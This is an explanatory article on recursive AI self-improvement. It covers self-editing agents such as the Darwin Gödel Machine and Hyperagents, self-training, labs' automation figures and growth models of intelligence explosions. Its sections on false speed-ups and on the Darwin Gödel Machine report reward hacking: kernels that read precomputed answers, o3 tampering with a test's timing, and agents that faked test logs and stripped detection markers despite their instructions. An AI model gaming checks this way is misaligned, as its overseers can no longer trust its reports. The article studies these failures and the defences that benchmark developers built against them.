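In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, had more success with a similar program. His autoresearch gives an AI agent the code for training a small language model. The agent repeatedly changes the code, trains the model for five minutes, and keeps the change if it makes the model better at predicting text that it was not trained on. Karpathy had already tuned this code by hand, but he reported that the agent still found about 20 changes that helped, out of about 700 it tried in two days. Together, they reduced the time needed to train a larger model to the level of GPT-2,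 a 2019 language model, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

This is better evidence than a 52-fold speed-up of inefficient code, because an expert had already worked on the code and the improvements still helped when the model was larger. But both models were tiny by modern standards. The blogger akiranin points out in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement now inevitable?* that autoresearch uses the best available language model to improve "a toy version of itself, at best". The model that proposes the changes does not benefit from them.

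### Why a large local gain can be small overall

AlphaEvolve made a kernel 23% faster but shortened training by only 1%, because the kernel took up only a small share of training time. Lambert used the same principle, Amdahl's law, to argue that AI research as a whole will speed up less than the parts that AI automates.

Suppose that a training run takes 100 hours and one routine accounts for 10 of them. If a model makes this routine 52 times faster, the run still takes about 90.2 hours. If the model removes the routine completely, the run takes 90 hours, and the overall speed-up is

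100 / 90 = 1.11

No improvement to this routine, however ingenious, can do better than that.

The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of the kernel's share of Gemini's training time. A kernel that becomes 1.23 times faster saves about 19% of its own running time (1 − 1/1.23). If this reduced total training time by 1%, the kernel must have accounted for about 5% of that time. Even an infinitely fast kernel would have made training only about 1.06 times faster.

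Another Google DeepMind system, AlphaDev, found faster ways to sort short lists. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* notes that these are now part of real-world code. According to DeepMind, they made sorting up to 70% faster for very short lists but only about 1.7% faster for lists of more than 250,000 items. The gain is smaller for long lists because sorting the short lists within them takes up only a small part of the total time.

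Benchmarks can hide this effect, because their developers choose tasks in which an improvement will show. Wang and colleagues started with 184 possible tasks for FrontierRefactor and discarded 78 because the target code took up less than half of the program's running time. Real programs often have no single part that takes up that much.

However, Amdahl's law limits only the gain from speeding up a single part, and gains across many parts can add up. If a model finds ten separate changes that each cut the training time by 1%, the total falls by nearly 10% (0.99^10 ≈ 0.904). Even a 1% saving can be worth millions of dollars when a training run costs hundreds of millions. The law explains why a large speed-up in one part is weak evidence of how much faster the whole process has become, and why a useful AI programmer would have to keep finding the next part that takes the most time.

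The limiting step may be human work rather than a program. Anthropic reports that as its models wrote more of the company's code, the time people needed to review it became a new bottleneck.

### Faster code and more capable models

A faster kernel produces the same model for less money. To get a better model, the developer has to spend the savings on something, such as a longer training run or more experiments. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues measured how a language model's loss L, the size of its prediction errors, falls as the amount of computation C grows:

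L ∝ C^(−0.05)

By this formula, doubling the computation reduces the loss by about 3.4%, and increasing the computation by 1% reduces the loss by about 0.05%. A small reduction in loss can noticeably improve a model's abilities, but a 1% saving in training time will not by itself make a model much better at programming.

Changes to the architecture or the learning rule can let a model learn more from each training step, rather than just run the same calculation faster. Both kinds of improvement count in the nanoGPT speedruns. One of the most important was Muon, a new optimiser that people invented, and developers have since used versions of it to train much larger models. Karpathy's autoresearch also evaluates changes by how well the model learns, so it can find changes that help a model learn more from each step.

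PostTrainBench tests more directly whether an AI agent can make a model more capable. In MiniMax's version, the agent is given four base models, which have learned only to predict text, and has 12 hours to teach them to do mathematics, write code, answer science questions and use software tools. It creates the training data, chooses the method and checks the results on its own. MiniMax reports scores of 0.42 for Claude Opus 4.7, 0.39 for GPT-5.5 and 0.37 for M3. These three models can evidently carry out the whole procedure, although, as akiranin notes, the task mostly calls for known methods. It also doesn't involve changing the base models' architecture.

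People still choose the goal in all of these cases, and Lambert expects agents to do best with a single score as the target. Success at optimising code therefore does not show that a model could design its entire successor.

### False speed-ups

A program can also get a good score without being faster. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced that its AI CUDA Engineer had written GPU kernels that were 10 to 100 times faster than ordinary PyTorch code. Other researchers soon tested them and found that one kernel with a claimed speed-up of about 150 times was three times slower than the original.

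Sakana then admitted that its system had found a flaw in the test. The testing program had calculated the correct answers itself, and some kernels could read those answers from the computer's memory instead of doing the calculation. Sakana apologised and revised its claims. The company had not asked for such kernels, but its system kept whatever scored well, and these ran very fast because they skipped the calculation.

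OpenAI's o3 did something similar in tests that METR described in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). When METR asked it to speed up a kernel, o3 wrote code that searched the testing program for the correct answer, returned it, and interfered with how the test measured time. Tao found that AlphaEvolve was also very good at exploiting weaknesses in the programs that checked its mathematical results. A stronger search is likely to find more of these weaknesses as well as more real improvements.

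Benchmark developers have responded to cheating in several ways. SWE-fficiency rejects code that saves an answer from one timed run to use in the next or that checks whether it is being tested. GSO uses a "Hack Detector" that compares a model's changes with the expert's solution and the tests, and lowers the score if it finds cheating. GSO's instructions, reproduced in Epoch AI's *GSO*, also tell the model not to optimise only for the inputs in the example script.

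Hidden tests enforce that instruction. GSO times the finished program on workloads that the model has not seen, whereas SWE-fficiency times it on the script that the model was given. *PerfAgent* (2026) cites this as the reason the same systems score much lower on GSO than on a shorter version of SWE-fficiency.

The method of averaging speedups also affects the result. Suppose a change makes a program 1,000 times faster on one test and ten times slower on another. The geometric mean of the two speedups (1,000 and 0.1) is 10, which would count as a large improvement. Shetty and colleagues use the harmonic mean, which is about 0.2, so the change counts as a slowdown.

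Finally, a measured speed-up can be false even without cheating, because a program's running time varies from run to run. Wang and colleagues timed each original program against itself 50 times. On a typical task, one run was occasionally 7% faster than another by chance. They count a new version as faster only if its speed-up exceeds this variation. This is a sensible rule for a benchmark, but it would reject a real saving of 1%, like the one AlphaEvolve found in Gemini's training. A system meant to improve its successor through many small savings will need much more precise measurements, and therefore more computing time for each change it tests.

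## What happens over successive rounds of self-improvement

AlphaEvolve and Karpathy's autoresearch improved other programs, but the improved programs did not make the next improvement. In several experiments since 2025, an AI agent edits itself, and the edited agent then makes further edits. Other experiments retrain a model several times in a row. AI companies also publish figures on how much of their research their models now do.

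### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A scaffold is ordinary code, so an agent that can edit programs can also edit its own scaffold. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that does this repeatedly. Like Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, it rewrites itself, but it tests each change instead of proving that the change is useful.

The system starts with one simple agent that uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet and has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. Each round has five steps.

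1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. Agents with high scores and few offspring have the best chance, but every agent in the archive has some chance.
2. The parent examines records of its own attempts at programming tasks and, following a fixed procedure, proposes a new feature for itself.
3. The parent adds this feature to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks. If it does well enough, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents attempt 200 in all.
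5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise, the system discards it.

The main test was SWE-bench, where an agent has to fix real problems from software projects by changing the code. The original agent solved 20.0% of the tasks, and the best agent after 80 rounds solved 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of smaller tasks in several programming languages, the success rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

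The agents changed their own file-editing tool, which could originally only show or replace a whole file, so that it could show selected lines and replace a single piece of text. Later agents also attempted a task several times and used a model to choose the best attempt. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents, so a system that kept only the top scorer would have discarded them.

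Two comparison runs help explain the gains. In one, the original agent did all the editing, even if its offspring had become better programmers. Performance improved at first, then levelled off well below that of the full system. The other run, which also did worse than the full system, kept no archive. Each new agent replaced the last, so one harmful edit made all later edits harder.

The first of these runs is close to the comparison that the third condition requires, between an old improver and a new one on the same task. It suggests that the edited agents were better at editing. But a full run took two weeks and cost about $22,000, as The Decoder also reports, while a comparison run cost about $10,000, so some of the full system's advantage may have come from the extra spending.

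The winning agents' scores are also somewhat too high, because the system chose the winners by their results on the same tasks. The best agent gained 24 percentage points, reaching 38.0%, on the 50 Polyglot tasks used in the search, but gained 16.5 points on the full benchmark.

The weights of Claude 3.5 Sonnet never changed, so the same model proposed the first edit and the eightieth, and only its tools and instructions improved. These improvements also helped the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks with the original scaffold and 59.5% with the evolved one. Zhang and colleagues say that such a system could in principle rewrite its own training code and produce a new model, but they did not try this because of the cost. The agents also could not change the archive or the way the system chose parents.

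Some of the agents cheated. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes an agent that was supposed to test its code but instead wrote a fake log showing that all the tests had passed. The log became part of the text the agent worked from, so it later treated the code as tested. The developers then asked the system to reduce this behaviour and measured its success with a program that looked for special markers in the agent's output. Some agents removed the markers, although their instructions forbade it, and one got a perfect score that way. The developers could see what had happened because the archive recorded every change.

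Cheating does more harm over many rounds than in a single test. An agent with an inflated score is more likely to become a parent, and its offspring inherit the code that produced the score.

### Good programmers and good ancestors

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent that is better at programming tasks is also better at improving itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested this assumption and found that it often fails. Some high-scoring agents had descendants that made little progress, while some mediocre ones had successful descendants. In evolutionary terms, high performance doesn't guarantee high evolvability. For example, a new feature might help an agent with its current tasks but make its code so complicated that the next edit is likely to break it.

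Their system, which Schmidhuber helped to develop, therefore judges an agent by its whole family:

family score = tasks passed by the agent and its descendants / tasks they attempted

Suppose agent A passes 30 of 60 tasks and its two descendants pass 20 of 60 each. The family score is 70/180, or 39%. Agent B passes only 24 tasks, but its two descendants pass 33 each, so its family score is 90/180, or 50%. This search usually selects B as the next parent, whereas a search guided by individual scores would select A. After each test, it also chooses whether to test an agent further or create a new one, so an agent that keeps failing uses little of the budget.

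Wang and colleagues measured how well each guide predicted an agent's long-term success as an ancestor, using a correlation where 1 is perfect and 0 is none. The guides in two earlier systems, one of them the Darwin Gödel Machine, had correlations between 0.27 and 0.44. The family score had a correlation of 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot.

The new search produced an agent that solved 56.67% of its SWE-bench tasks, compared with 53.33% for the better of the earlier systems, and took less than half the processor time. On a set of 60 tasks, that gap would be only two tasks, so the time saving is the more convincing result. The evolved scaffold also worked with a larger model on a related benchmark, where it matched the best officially checked human-designed agents.

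Rising benchmark scores are weaker evidence of recursion than they seem, because a line of agents can get better at its tasks while getting no better, or even worse, at producing improved successors.

### Agents that edit the editing procedure

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the procedure that turns an agent's failures into instructions for the next edit, and designed it for programming. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made this procedure editable too in *Hyperagents*. A hyperagent is a single program with one part that does the task and another that edits hyperagents, including the editing part itself.

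This brought no clear benefit in programming. The success rate on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, roughly the same gain as before. The researchers then gave the system two other tasks. The agent had to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and to design a reward function, the formula used to score how well a simulated robot moves as it trains.

After 100 rounds, the typical score had risen from 0 to 0.71 for predicting acceptance and from 0.06 to 0.37 for designing rewards. When the original editing part did all the editing, the scores were only 0 and 0.21. The unmodified Darwin Gödel Machine did badly on both tasks. A version that people had adapted to the tasks by hand reached 0.59 and 0.35, and the hyperagents' lead over it was not statistically significant. The hyperagents therefore roughly matched what people had achieved by hand, which is useful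 but does not show that they can go far beyond it.

A further experiment tested the editors directly. Zhang and colleagues took editing parts that had evolved on the first two tasks and gave them a new one, which was to grade solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. Each editor stayed fixed and had 50 attempts to improve a simple starting agent. They measured

editor's gain = test score of its best new agent − test score of the starting agent

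The original editor's typical gain was zero, while the evolved editors achieved large gains. A follow-up test showed that nearly all the benefit came from the editing part rather than from the task skills the agent already had. The evolved editors' self-modifications included a permanent memory and a way to track which changes had worked.

This is some of the best evidence that a system can improve its own ability to improve, because the old and new editors had the same task and the same number of attempts. But the starting agent scored zero because it did not give its answers in the required format, and after 50 attempts the original editor had usually failed to raise that score. As with the optimisers that trained themselves, much of the progress was a recovery from a low starting point. Zhang and colleagues say that their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement. The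 model's weights stayed fixed here too, as did the tests and, in the main experiments, the way the system chose parents.

Other systems from 2026 change different parts of the process. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) describes AIDE², in which an outer agent rewrites the scaffold of an inner research agent and keeps only changes that hold up on separate benchmarks. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026), the evaluators evolve along with the agents. One run on research papers produces a writer, a reviewer and an adversarial reviewer. Better evaluators could keep the tasks challenging, but scores can't be compared between rounds when the evaluator changes. The paper therefore also tests the agents on held-out tasks.

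### Why repeated revision levels off

Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, ask when a coding agent that keeps revising its work will run out of improvements. They begin with a simple limit. If a quality score cannot exceed 1, then

gain in round 1 + gain in round 2 + … ≤ 1 − starting score

A program that starts at 0.4 on a scale capped at 1 can gain at most 0.6 in total, even over infinitely many rounds, so its gains must eventually shrink towards zero. This limit comes from the scale. An agent's score on SWE-bench can't pass 100%, however capable the agent becomes, and we would need harder tasks to measure whether it was still improving.

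Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues suggest that a fixed model does not guarantee steadily shrinking gains. In their account, gains fade if the set of changes an agent can make stays fixed, but may continue for longer if the agent can enlarge that set. For example, an agent might write a script to run one test separately from the others. In later rounds, it can check changes that it could not have checked before, although its model is the same. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues assume, but do not prove, that the model sets a final ceiling that no scaffold can raise.

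Xue and Yang found in 2026 that letting a model design its own improvement process worked better than using one designed in advance for strong models but worse for mediocre ones.

One study found that revision levels off. Agents based on Claude models had four rounds to fix each of 55 real software problems. The gain from each extra round shrank towards zero, although the problems still unsolved were also the hardest. In 401 working sessions in which people used AI to write software, the amount of code changed fell steadily from one saved version to the next.

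Programmers who worked before AI tools existed show the same pattern in a sample of 9,395 sessions. The decline may therefore have nothing to do with the limits of AI, since a nearly finished program needs fewer changes. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues say they cannot determine the cause from the data. They propose an experiment that might identify it by keeping the model fixed and adding abilities to the scaffold one at a time, but they have not carried it out.

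The Darwin Gödel Machine's first comparison run is a rough version of that experiment. With the same model throughout, progress faded when the editor stayed fixed and lasted longer when it could change. This supports the idea that a changing scaffold can postpone the plateau, although the difference in cost weakens the comparison.

Using more agents does not necessarily help. When 30 agents from one family of models worked on the 55 problems, there was at least one problem that none of them solved, and 23 that most of them failed. Similar models tend to make the same mistakes, so voting often fails to correct them.

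### Training on self-generated data

A fixed model limits how far self-improvement can go, but changing its weights might raise that limit. One way to change them is to train the model on data it has produced.

1. The model attempts a large number of problems, several times each.
2. A checker keeps the correct solutions. For a program, it can run tests, and for a calculation, it can compare the answer with a known one.
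3. Training adjusts the weights so that the model becomes more likely to produce solutions like these.
4. The new model attempts the next set of problems.

A model can learn from its own answers if a checker identifies which ones are right. Suppose the model solves a problem on only 20% of its attempts. Ten attempts will include at least one correct solution about 89% of the time (1 − 0.8^10). The model could already produce this solution, but not reliably. It learns little from problems it always solves and nothing from problems it never solves, so the gains from a fixed set of problems tend to fade as more of them fall into these two groups.

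Without a checker, the model has to judge its own answers. An error that it judges to be correct then enters the training data, and the next model repeats it with more confidence. Repeated training can also make the answers less varied. If one round's data happens to omit an unusual but correct approach, the next model is less likely to produce it. Chen and colleagues list both the self-confirming loop and the loss of diversity among the typical failures of self-improving systems.

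Evidence suggests that a model's revisions of its own answers are unreliable even when no further training is involved. Without outside feedback, language models largely fail to correct their own reasoning, and trying can make their answers worse. In a study of literary translation by nine models, revision mainly improved fluency and style, with smaller and less consistent gains in faithfulness to the original.

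Each round can also improve the model by less than the one before. In *ToolACE-DEV* (2025), a model with eight billion weights generated its own training data for using software tools, from 10,000 requests in each of three rounds. Its scores rose every round, but by smaller amounts. The paper suggests that once the model was confident enough in its answers, training on its own data could improve it only a little.

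Self-training is closer than a self-edited scaffold to the loop Good imagined, because the model itself changes and then produces training data for its successor. But the architecture and learning rule stay the same, so this is still learning rather than redesign.

### Agents that train other models

An agent can also take over the work of the people who train a model. *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Amazon that post-trained Nemotron, Nvidia's 30-billion-weight model. The goal was a high score in a public competition on logic puzzles.

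In each of the campaign's four rounds, eight agents worked separately. One repeated the standard training to measure how much the results varied by chance, and the other seven tried different changes to the data or the training code. Another agent then read their results and rewrote the search policy, a document that included the best settings so far, a list of approaches that had failed and instructions for the next round. People prepared the original training code but did not intervene after that.

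| Round | Internal score | Competition score |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The best human entry scored 0.87, and the system ranked eighth out of about 4,000. This is impressive for automated engineering, since a training run at this scale costs far more than the five-minute runs in Karpathy's autoresearch.

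In the third round, the agents found ways to do much better on equations in the internal test, but the competition score hardly moved. In response, the system requested changes for the fourth round that might lower the internal score but improve the competition score. Shi and colleagues consider this a discovery because the system revised what it counted as evidence. That is partly true, but the system already had permanent instructions to trust the competition score over the internal one and to watch the gap between them.

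The record also provides little evidence about whether the system became better at research. Shi and colleagues ran only one campaign and did not compare it with one in which the search policy stayed fixed. Later rounds might have done as well without the revised policy, just by making more attempts. The system also read the competition scores after every round, so the scores guided the search and were not a fully independent test of it.

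Every round started from the same original model and training code, and only the search policy carried over. In an earlier version, specialised agents continued from each other's unfinished work, but this failed. Shi and colleagues think unnoticed variations accumulated along with the intended changes, making it impossible to tell which changes had helped. The trained model played no part in training its successor.

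In September 2026, researchers in China divided self-improving AI into five levels, with people leading most of the development at the lower ones, according to Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*. Their paper has not been peer reviewed. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* summarises what appears to be the same scheme, by Duan and colleagues, as a progression from carrying out improvements to improving the process of improvement. Hyperagents and the Amazon system both do a little of the latter, within limits that people set. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* does not claim that its own system reaches the fifth level. It counts a gain as self-improvement only if a parallel line of agents shows what would have happened otherwise, and the Amazon campaign had no such line.

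*PARETORSI-GYM* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can keep improving a model in several subjects at once. Over five rounds, an agent searched for public datasets on mathematics, programming, science, medicine and finance, and trained a small model on examples it selected from them. It then looked at the results and revised a written list of principles for the next round. It could continue from any earlier version of the model. The final scores came from tests that the agent never saw.

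The gains were small. The best of the three agents, Claude Code with Opus 5, improved the models by an average of 2.3 percentage points. An agent based on GPT-5.6 Sol improved them by 0.6 points, and one based on a DeepSeek model made them 0.3 points worse. Improving a model in one subject often made it worse in another. For instance, one model's medical score rose from 23.65% to 38.46%, while its mathematics score fell from 38.92% to 34.64%.

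These averages describe the version that did best on the tests the agent could see, which in seven of nine cases was not the last version. For the Claude agent, the average gain after the fifth round works out to only about 1.0 point, so further rounds had undone over half of the improvement. A developer can always go back to the best version, but the agents clearly failed to keep building on their own progress.

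The scaffold mattered a lot here too. With the same model doing the research, average gains ranged from 0.2 to 4.3 points depending on the scaffold.

### What laboratories report about their own research

AI companies have gone through more rounds than any of these experiments, since each of their models can help build the next. But the figures they publish mostly show how much of the work AI does, rather than what one round contributes to another.

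Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its software in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. Chen and colleagues use the essay containing this figure to frame their survey, and say explicitly that they do not treat the essay as evidence. Even if the figure is accurate, it is hard to interpret. If engineers keep writing 20,000 lines a month and Claude adds 80,000, Claude's share is 80%, but research does not necessarily advance five times as fast. The extra code might be mostly tests and small tools that nobody would otherwise have bothered to write.

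A second figure measures more directly who does the research. In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development as of August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work. The ratings came from Anthropic's own models and might exaggerate Claude's role. But the exaggeration would have had to grow greatly within six months to explain the whole increase, so some of the increase is probably real.

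OpenAI announced in the same month that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI based this claim on its own measurements. People still direct the system and choose the priorities. The technology site Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

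*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports that MiniMax's M2.7 model spent 100 rounds improving a programming scaffold without human help, and raised the score on the company's own tests by 30%. This total does not show whether the gains grew or shrank over successive rounds. MiniMax also says that the model does 30% to 50% of the daily work of developing new versions, while researchers set the goals and decide on the next steps.

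Outside researchers have tested whether AI can do the less routine parts of research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) used two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave agents the central question of each paper, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers' authors then graded the results.

The agents completed all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on either question. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not have found the answers online or learned them in training. This makes the study a better test of original research than most benchmarks. But two papers are a very small sample, and authors may undervalue an approach that differs from their own. Anthropic and OpenAI have also released more capable models since the study appeared in July 2026.

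The results are compatible with the companies' figures. An AI could lead a quarter of a laboratory's projects, all with clear goals and measurable results, and still fail at questions where it first has to work out what would count as an answer.

In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a review for the RAND Corporation, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (October 2026) found that AI already automates significant parts of AI research, but that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor. The finding is limited to disclosed systems because outsiders can judge only what companies choose to publish. The researchers note that companies do not systematically report how much of their research AI has automated, how much computing power goes to AI-directed experiments, or how much of each model's improvement comes from ideas generated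 by AI. The last figure would be the most useful for judging recursion, but it is probably also the hardest to measure, since researchers who work with a model all day may not know whether an idea was theirs or the model's.

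## What decides whether gains speed up or fade

The laboratories' figures show how much research AI does, but not whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner. Economists and AI researchers usually approach that question through one equation:

dA/dt = k × A^r

Here A is an AI system's capability, dA/dt is how fast it is improving, and k is a constant that sets the overall pace. The returns exponent, r, measures how strongly present capability raises the rate of further improvement. Each doubling of A takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before.

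- If r is below 1, every doubling takes longer than the one before. With r = 0.5, for example, it takes about 1.4 times as long. Capability never stops growing, but its percentage growth fades.
- If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time, and growth is exponential.
- If r is above 1, every doubling takes less time than the last. The times add up to a finite total, so A becomes infinite on a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity.

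The philosopher Toby Ord, who analyses the equation in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), doubts that anyone in the field takes the infinity literally. Something will stop the growth before it becomes infinite, but the equation might still describe a large part of the growth up to that point.

### More researchers against harder ideas

Ord shows how r follows from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

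dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find, the effect that Thorstad stresses. Because β is above 0, percentage growth must slow down if the number of human researchers stays fixed.

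Now suppose that AI does the research, and let A stand for efficiency, meaning how many AI researchers a given amount of computing power can run. With an amount C of computing power, the number of researchers is L = C × A. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1−β) = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

While C stays fixed, r = 1 + λ − β. Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, because each gain in efficiency then adds more useful research than the harder problems take away.

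Suppose λ is 0.6 and the first doubling takes a year. If β is 0.4, then r is 1.2, and each doubling takes 13% less time than the last. The tenth takes about three and a half months, and infinitely many doublings fit into 7.7 years. If β is 0.8, then r is 0.8, and each doubling takes 15% longer than the last. The tenth takes about three and a half years.

The derivation assumes that AI can already do the whole job of a human researcher. If some of the work still needs people, the effective number of researchers does not grow in proportion to A, and Amdahl's law limits the gain. The derivation also counts only the number of AI researchers, A, and assumes they are all equally clever. Ord therefore calls the result a "labour explosion" and suggests treating it as a lower bound, since AI could also work on becoming more intelligent.

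### How long each round takes

The equation treats improvement as continuous. In practice, a laboratory designs a model, trains it, tests it, and only then uses it to help develop the next one. Ord calls the length of one such round the generation time. Suppose that each round doubles capability.

- If every round takes six months, capability grows fourfold each year, which is exponential growth.
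- If the first round takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the last, the rounds take 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on. Endlessly many fit into twelve months, so capability passes every finite level within a year.
- If the rounds shorten in the same way but can never take less than one month, the fourth round already reaches this floor. From then on, capability doubles every month. Growth is exponential again, although it now amounts to about 4,000-fold a year.

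With such a minimum round length, larger gains per round can't make capability infinite within a finite time, because only a finite number of rounds fit into any year and each adds a finite amount. If the rounds shorten fast enough, capability does become infinite within a finite time, even if each round adds just one point. Yudkowsky's researchers, who think faster with every new computer they design, reach infinity because their rounds shrink towards zero.

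Ord thinks real rounds are very unlikely to do this. A successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology takes decades to develop, a better way of training models takes months, and a new scaffold can take seconds. The fast rounds change only a small part of the system, so he expects them to run out of improvements quickly. He finds it plausible that progress will speed up as AI replaces slower human work, settle into a faster exponential when the rounds can't get any shorter, and then level off.

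While such a process is under way, it would be hard to tell how it will end. If monthly growth rises from 10% to 20% to 30% and keeps rising this way, capability grows faster than any exponential but never becomes infinite. Ord argues that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity without strong assumptions about what happens later. Change could also be drastic without a singularity. If AI made research ten times faster and the pace then stayed constant, every year would bring a decade of progress at the old pace.

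### Gain, hardness and delay

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, asks when one small improvement leads to a larger one. He uses a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections:

R = χ × a / σ

The gain, a, is how strongly a better AI could raise the productivity of later research. A share of this gain, χ, survives review, testing and training and reaches the next system. The hardness, σ, is how quickly research becomes less productive as capability rises. Improvements amplify one another if R is above 1 and die away if it is below 1. In Jones's model, λ corresponds to the gain and β to the hardness, so if χ is 1, R exceeds 1 exactly when r does.

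In one of Burtsev's scenarios, the acceleration is temporary. Capability runs from 0 today to 1, the most that a given research approach allows, and the gain is always 3. At the start, half of the gain gets through and the hardness is 2, so R is 0.75. At a capability of 0.2, 88% gets through and the hardness is 2.5, so R is just above 1. At 0.5, nearly all of the gain gets through, but the hardness has risen to 4, so R is back to about 0.75. The system keeps the capability it has gained. A new approach could raise that maximum and start another temporary acceleration.

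The delay before an improvement leads to better research limits how fast improvements can amplify each other. If R is 1.5 and the delay is six months, the effect of an improvement can grow at most 1.5-fold every six months, or 2.25-fold a year, however many people and chips the laboratory adds. In Burtsev's simplest model, extra people and chips speed up progress without changing R, so fast progress is not evidence that improvements are amplifying each other.

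Burtsev also shows that several laboratories can pass the threshold together even when none does alone. Suppose each of two laboratories has an R of 0.6 from its own research and gets another 0.6 from the other's. Their combined R is 1.2. Such an intelligence explosion would be closer to Hanson's picture than to Yudkowsky's, because it depends on ideas spreading.

Nobody has measured the gain or the hardness, so Burtsev chose values to illustrate different outcomes. In his scenarios, getting from 50% to 80% of the ceiling takes 72 years without feedback, about 12 years with a gain of 3, and less than six months with a gain of 15.

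### Estimates of the returns

Researchers measuring the returns usually estimate the ratio λ/β, which some also call r. The ratio and Ord's exponent both exceed 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, but their values differ. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the ratio is 1.5 and the exponent is 1.2. A ratio of 1.5 means that when research effort grows steadily, efficiency doubles 1.5 times for each doubling of effort.

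Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, concluded from such estimates that automated research could overcome diminishing returns. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, gave a probability of about 60% that an explosion driven by software alone would fit more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about 20% that it would fit more than ten years of progress into less than one.

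The two papers are not independent evidence, because both draw heavily on the same set of estimates from 2024, as Davidson and Houlden acknowledge. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) presents estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Much of the probability lies above 1, but the ranges are very wide and include values below it. Ho and Whitfill also point out that the available measures of research effort and its results are poor.

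*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler calculation, dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. It assumes that both triple every year, which gives a ratio of 1. But the result depends heavily on which estimate of efficiency growth is used. The paper lists estimates from 1.5-fold a year, for training small models, to tenfold, for the whole process of building a model. If research effort triples every year, these give ratios of about 0.4 and 2.1.

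For chips, the same calculation gives a ratio of about 5, because the number of transistors grew by 35% a year while research effort grew by about 7%. The chip industry needed ever more researchers, yet it would be far above the threshold if its own products could do all the research, including developing new factories. So gains could speed up even if ideas get harder to find.

### Is AI progress accelerating?

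Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI's contribution to research is already large enough to keep progress accelerating without more people or chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Raising the score by one point takes about 15% more effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If the ratio of returns is 1, a 15% gain in algorithmic efficiency takes 15% more research effort. Acceleration can then sustain itself only if a model that scores one point higher makes research at least 15% more productive.

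They estimate that the actual figure is about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded (1.09^16 ≈ 4).

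The 9% could easily be too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff very probably overestimated the benefit, and if the true gain was twofold, the figure falls to about 4%. But the 15% threshold is just as uncertain. If efficiency grows tenfold a year rather than threefold, the threshold drops to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. The effect per point is also probably rising, so an average since early 2025 may understate the current effect. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's nine authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

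Ramez Naam puts the threshold much further away. He calculates that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger, whereas an increase from 9% to 15% is less than a doubling. Both calculations imply that the feedback is still too weak to sustain itself, but their results differ too much to show how close it is.

The index shows one acceleration and then a steady rise. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI reported that the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Its data up to September 2026 show a rise of about 14 points a year since September 2024. By Cunningham and colleagues' conversion, that rate requires effective compute to grow roughly ninefold each year.

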